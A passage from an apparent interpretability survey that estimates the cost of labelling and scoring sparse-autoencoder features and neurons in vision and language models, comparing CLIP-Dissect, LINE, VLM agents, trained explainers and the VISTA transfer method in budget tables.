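The ranking may also differ for SAE features, which the study didn't test. The researchers expect methods based on language models to do better on them, because a feature with a single meaning is easier to describe from its top images. Specialist raters might change the ranking too, since crowd workers may favour simple labels over more precise ones they don't understand.

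## What it costs to label every feature in a model

The crowd workers in the human study judged labels for only 200 neurons. An SAE on a single layer has thousands of features, and every layer can have its own SAE. For $F$ features, the total cost is

$$C=C_{\mathrm{once}}+F\,(c_{\mathrm{label}}+c_{\mathrm{score}})$$

Here $C_{\mathrm{once}}$ is the cost of work done once, such as running the probing set through the subject model. The other two terms are the costs of producing one label and of scoring it.

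### A budget for 8,192 features

The example is the SAE that Ferrando and colleagues trained on a middle layer of Gemma 3's vision encoder. The budget rests on these assumptions:

- A GPU hour costs $2.
- A million VLM tokens cost $2, whether the VLM reads or writes them.
- The probing set has 50,000 photographs.
- An image takes 256 tokens, as in Gemma 3, and the instructions and label together take 200.
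- Generating a picture takes 4.3 seconds, as it does in LINE.

The two prices are round numbers chosen for the example, not quotes from a provider. The table lists GPU hours and tokens separately so readers can substitute their own prices.

Training the SAE on 1.28 million photographs took six GPU hours and cost $12. At the same speed, recording activations on 50,000 photographs takes about 14 minutes and costs 50 cents. The totals in the table include this recording because every method needs it, but they leave out the training.

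Labelling the whole SAE with CLIP-Dissect takes eight minutes, at an average of 0.06 seconds per neuron. A VLM call with five images uses 1,480 tokens. LINE takes about 500 seconds per feature. The table's figures for the agent are based on the earlier estimates of 85,000 tokens and 25 pictures for a seven-call run, and 708,000 tokens and 115 pictures for a 25-call run. The last column multiplies the cost by 27 to cover one SAE for each of the encoder's layers.

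| Method | GPU hours | Tokens (millions) | Cost, one SAE | Cost, 27 SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 0.4 | 0 | $0.74 | $20 |
| One VLM call, five images | 0.2 | 12 | $25 | $670 |
| LINE | 1,138 | 0 | $2,280 | $61,500 |
| Agent, 7 calls | 245 | 696 | $1,880 | $50,800 |
| Agent, 25 calls | 1,126 | 5,800 | $13,850 | $374,000 |

Labelling every feature with LINE would take one GPU an estimated 47 days, or about 1,130 hours. That is close to the rate its developers, Zaigrajew and colleagues, experienced. Their listed runs took 307 GPU hours for 2,428 neurons, an average of 455 seconds each. Generating the pictures of the starting classes once and reusing them would reduce LINE's total to about 650 GPU hours.

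The cost of the VLM calls depends heavily on how many tokens the VLM uses per image. At 1,000 tokens per image, it would rise from $25 to about $86. Running Gemma 3 27B on a rented GPU could be cheaper than buying tokens. If the GPU performs 100 trillion operations a second, labelling the SAE from five images per feature would take 2.2 hours and cost about $4. Writing the labels one token at a time uses the GPU less efficiently, so the actual time and cost could be several times higher.

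The longer agent run would cost considerably less with a provider that discounts repeated text. Skipping the 502 features that never fired reduces the cost per feature by about 6% for any method.

### Scoring can cost more than labelling

These totals exclude the cost of independently scoring the finished labels. The next table gives the cost of scoring one label for each of the 8,192 features, using the sample sizes from earlier sections.

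| Score | Needed for one label | Cost for 8,192 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, SigLIP's predictions | one text encoding | about $1 |
| Detection F1, VLM as judge | 100 photographs, 30,000 tokens | $490 |
| AUC or MAD | 50 generated pictures | $980 |
| Correlation, crowd workers | 180 photographs, three people each | $17,700 |

Under these assumptions, writing a label from five images costs 0.3 cents and generating a picture costs 0.24 cents. Scoring the label on 50 generated pictures therefore costs 40 times as much as writing it. Even with a generator that takes only 0.8 seconds per picture, scoring the label would cost over seven times as much as writing it.

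LINE and MAIA already test candidate labels on generated pictures. Because they use those pictures to choose the label, an independent score requires new ones, which would add another $980.

Someone who only wants to know how well a method works on average can score a random sample of its labels. In tests by Zaigrajew and colleagues, the AUC of CLIP-Dissect's labels had a standard deviation of 0.19, so a sample of 400 would give a standard error of about 0.01 for the mean. The pictures would cost $48. But scoring a sample doesn't reveal which of the remaining 7,792 labels are wrong.

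### How scoring text features became cheaper

Researchers who study language models faced the same problem earlier, because their SAEs are often much larger. The standard way to score a label was simulation, in which a language model uses the label to predict the feature's activation on every token of a text. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) proposed several cheaper scores.

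Detection uses the language model only to classify whether a text activates the feature. Fuzzing marks some tokens in the text and uses the language model to check whether the marks are in the right places. Embedding scoring uses a small model to turn the label and the texts into vectors, then compares the vectors, much as CLIP similarity does for images.

The table gives their estimates for scoring 100,000 features on 100 pieces of text each, at 2024 prices. The scorers were Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial one.

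| Score | Input tokens per feature | Cost with Llama | Cost with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The quicker form of simulation requires the probabilities that the scorer assigns to the tokens in its prompt, but providers of the leading commercial models didn't reveal those probabilities. Embedding scoring needed only 4,000 tokens per feature and cost about $50 for all 100,000 features.

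More expensive scoring methods did not always agree better with human ratings. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 labels fitted pieces of text, and compared the ratings with the automatic scores. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, but only 0.32 for embedding. They recommend embedding scores for roughly separating good labels from bad ones.

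Writing the labels was much cheaper than scoring them. Paulo and colleagues estimated that labelling a million features would cost $200, with 40 examples of 32 tokens for each feature. That figure seems to be based on a lower token price than their scoring estimates, which work out to about 34 cents per million tokens for Llama. At that price, the examples alone would cost $435. Even at 2,000 tokens per label, scoring by detection takes over eight times as many tokens as labelling.

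The research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2, an early language model, would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

Scoring has become cheaper since then. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) used Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. At Jev's October 2026 price of $0.042 per million input tokens, detection for 100,000 features costs $58, a tenth of the 2024 estimate for Llama. Simulation costs $931 with a two-point scale and $2,222 with a ten-point scale, because Jev has to process the scale again for every token it scores.

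Smaller samples reduce the cost further. Chen calculated the cost of scoring 425,984 features from the language model Gemma 2 2B, using one SAE of about 16,000 features for each of its 26 layers. With 640 tokens of text per feature, detection would cost $32 and take 17 hours, and simulation would cost $794 and take 156 hours.

The caption-based score that Chiaburu and colleagues used for images could also cost less if someone captioned a fixed set of photographs once and had a cheap text model compare each label with the captions. At Jev's price, reading 100 captions of 100 tokens for each of 8,192 labels would cost about $3.50, plus the cost of the questions.

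### Cheap tests that don't test the label

A cheap score is useful only if it depends on the label, but Chen found that a common fuzzing test barely required a label. The test data came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features and their labels. In 91% of the texts that activated a feature, the strongest activation was exactly in the middle. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked gave 97.9% accuracy, averaged over active and inactive texts, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the labels.

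Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the program's code. A rule that used only the number of marks, which depends less on this reconstruction, scored 96.9%. The language models showed little sign of using the position of the marks as a shortcut, but only 16 items per model could have revealed this.

Shuffling the labels among the features is a good way to check whether the scores depend on the labels. In Chen's detection test on 50 features, Jev got 80% right with the real labels and 50% with shuffled ones, so its answers did depend on them. Checking every feature doubles the cost of scoring, but a sample is enough. *CoSy* ran a similar check on generated pictures, using random class names. The AUC for the random names was close to 0.5, so the artificial look of the pictures doesn't seem to raise the score by itself.

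### Training a small explainer

Training a smaller model for the task can reduce the cost per label. Transluce, a research lab, did this in 2024 to label all 458,752 neurons in one type of layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Its system writes varied descriptions for each neuron, and a model trained to imitate human judgement picks the best. Transluce then trained another model to write descriptions like the successful ones.

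Labelling every neuron this way cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. At that price, 8,192 features would cost $377, about 15 times as much as a single VLM call for each. The comparison is rough because one figure comes from text and the other from images, but it shows that a specially trained explainer isn't cheap if the system also writes and scores many candidate labels.

A cheaper explainer may be good enough. Paulo and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels scored little better than Llama 3.1 70B's, at about nine times the estimated cost. They had designed their prompts for Llama, so Claude might have done better with different prompts. In vision, Meissen and colleagues found that an open model with 8 billion parameters scored within a point of GPT-4.1.

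Small scorers seem riskier than small explainers. Chen trained a model with 22.7 million parameters to predict from a label which tokens activate a feature. Its score fell by 63% when the strongest activation was no longer in the middle of the text. A copy trained without labels reached 83% of the original's score on the usual texts, so the model could learn much of the task without them. Two ready-made open models with 322 and 421 million parameters did no better with real labels than with shuffled ones.

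Labelling all 8,192 features in a vision SAE directly with a large VLM costs about $25, at 0.3 cents per label. The VLM could instead write training examples for a small explainer, but 10,000 of them would cost about $30, and the small model would also learn the large one's mistakes. Training would be worthwhile for a much larger set of features, or if the small model could match the labels of a method as expensive as LINE.

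### Using costly methods only for doubtful labels

A researcher can also label every feature cheaply and use a costly method only where the first label looks doubtful. If $q$ is the share of doubtful labels, the average cost per feature is

$$c_{\mathrm{cheap}}+q\,c_{\mathrm{costly}}$$

Suppose a VLM labels all 8,192 features from five images each, steering gives every feature a second label, and LINE then relabels the 20% of features whose two labels agree least. The LINE step would take 228 GPU hours. All three steps would cost about $480 in total, compared with $2,280 for using LINE on every feature.

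Some evidence supports choosing features this way. Ferrando and colleagues found that the more closely a label from top images agreed with the steering label, the higher its AUC and mean activation on generated pictures. Other signs of a bad label, such as a low matching score from CLIP-Dissect, are also almost free to obtain.

LINE's results suggest that many features don't need its full search, because the winning label was already among the starting classes for about three quarters of neurons.

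It is hard to predict which features will benefit from a costlier method. Agreement between two labels predicts the quality of the cheap label, but not whether LINE or an agent would find a better one. Many features with doubtful labels may have no simple meaning. In the Gemma 3 SAE, about 2,700 live features had no label that passed the minimum scores. Running LINE on all of them would take about 375 GPU hours and cost $750, and might produce very few good labels. It would be sensible to try it on 50 of them first.

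### Labelling only the features that matter for a task

Most questions about a network don't require a label for every feature. In the test where MAIA had to separate dogs from their backgrounds, it examined only the 50 most informative neurons. Running LINE on 50 neurons takes about seven GPU hours and costs $14.

Zaigrajew and colleagues also used LINE this way. For classes such as "bathing cap", they labelled the five features most closely linked to the class but responding to something other than the object itself. At 500 seconds each, labelling five features takes about 42 minutes. Choosing the features usually takes little extra compute, since the necessary activations are already in the table from the recording step.

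Some features don't affect the task, such as the "fishing" neurons that Describe-and-Dissect found in a satellite-image classifier. A quick deletion test beforehand would have saved the cost of labelling them.

Labelling a few selected features works only when the researcher knows what to look for. Hernandez and colleagues needed labels for a whole network to find the neurons that reacted to printed text. A test on ordinary photographs might have ranked those neurons as unimportant, because they caused errors only when the text was misleading. For finding unknown problems, cheap labels for every feature are probably more useful than careful labels for a few.

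### Reusing labels from a text dictionary

Language models already have large SAEs whose features other people have labelled. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents VISTA, a method that reuses these labels for images. The paper estimates that relabelling the features of Gemma 2 2B would take about half a million requests to a language model. At 0.3 cents per request, that would cost about $1,500.

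VISTA connects a vision encoder to a language model through a projector, a small trained layer that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can use. Projectors normally learn only to help the language model give the right answer. VISTA adds a second aim, which is that the language model's existing SAE should be able to rebuild the image vectors accurately:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}+\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l\in M}\lVert \mathrm{SAE}_l(e^l)-e^l\rVert_2^2$$

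The first term measures errors in the answers. In the second, $e^l$ is the vector for an image patch at layer $l$ of the language model, and $M$ is the set of layers where VISTA applies the constraint. The encoder, the language model and the SAEs stay fixed. After training, a patch that shows a dog should activate the text feature already labelled "dog".

Kravets and colleagues asked a language model whether the labels of the most active text features matched something in the image. VISTA more than tripled the share of labels that matched. To test whether labels applied to the right part of the image, they checked whether the patch that activated a feature most was inside the box around the named object. The result depended heavily on the vision encoder. With Gemma 2 2B, the patch was inside the box 93% of the time for DINOv2, 70% for I-JEPA and 20% for CLIP.

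They also changed the features directly. Subtracting an object's direction from its patches, or adding another object's direction, changed what the language model described there. This worked 35% better than the best vision-only method for removing objects and 47% better for replacing them. The results support the labels, because changing the image features affected the language model's descriptions much as the text labels would suggest.

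Kravets and colleagues call the additional computation negligible, which is reasonable for someone who has to train a projector anyway. Anyone else pays for the training once. It uses about 1.26 million examples. If each has 1,000 tokens and passes once forwards and once backwards through Gemma 2 2B, the training takes about 13 million trillion operations. At 100 trillion operations a second, that takes 36 GPU hours and costs $73. This is more than it costs to label one vision SAE with VLM calls, but far less than half a million new labels would cost.

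However, VISTA's labels describe what happens after the vision encoder's output has passed through a trained projector into a language model, not the features of the encoder itself. VISTA can't label a neuron in ResNet-50 or a feature in the Gemma 3 vision SAE. Like a fixed word list, it probably also can't accurately label a visual pattern that has no counterpart in the text SAE.

The constraint also slightly lowered most of Gemma 2 2B's results on standard tests, but improved most of Llama 3.1 8B's. Anyone who replaces an existing VLM's projector in order to study it is then studying a somewhat different model.

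### Why published costs can't be ranked directly

Oikarinen and Weng timed CLIP-Dissect and three older methods on the same neurons and GPU, but they did so before large VLMs were used for labelling and gave no prices. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared the accuracy of four methods on the same neurons but timed only LINE. Combining figures from different papers can't replace a single test of accuracy, run time and cost.

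Run time depends on how well the program uses the hardware, as well as on the amount of computation. Chen ran an 8-billion-parameter model on 11,590 texts using an H200, a very fast GPU. The run took two hours and ten minutes, but the GPU was busy only 4.6% of that time because it had to wait for the computer's main processor to handle the output. A better program could have finished much sooner on the same hardware.

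Papers also include different things in their totals. LINE's breakdown includes loading the models, which takes about 3% of the time when LINE processes 50 neurons together and would take a larger share for a single neuron. CLIP-Dissect's average spreads the one-time work over thousands of neurons. Failed runs also raise the cost per usable description. MAIA initially gave no description for about 20 of 100 neurons in ViT-B/16, so each usable description cost about 25% more than the average run.

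The cost also depends on the model's price. Paulo and colleagues estimate that the same detection test costs over nine times as much with Claude as with Llama. Even estimates from the same research group can differ widely. EleutherAI's estimate of $1,300 for 1.5 million features is $867 per million, more than four times the $200 per million in the paper.

A fair comparison would use the same features, probing set and GPU for every method. It would report the one-time cost separately from the cost per feature, count failed runs, and list the tokens and GPU hours so that others could recalculate the cost when prices change.
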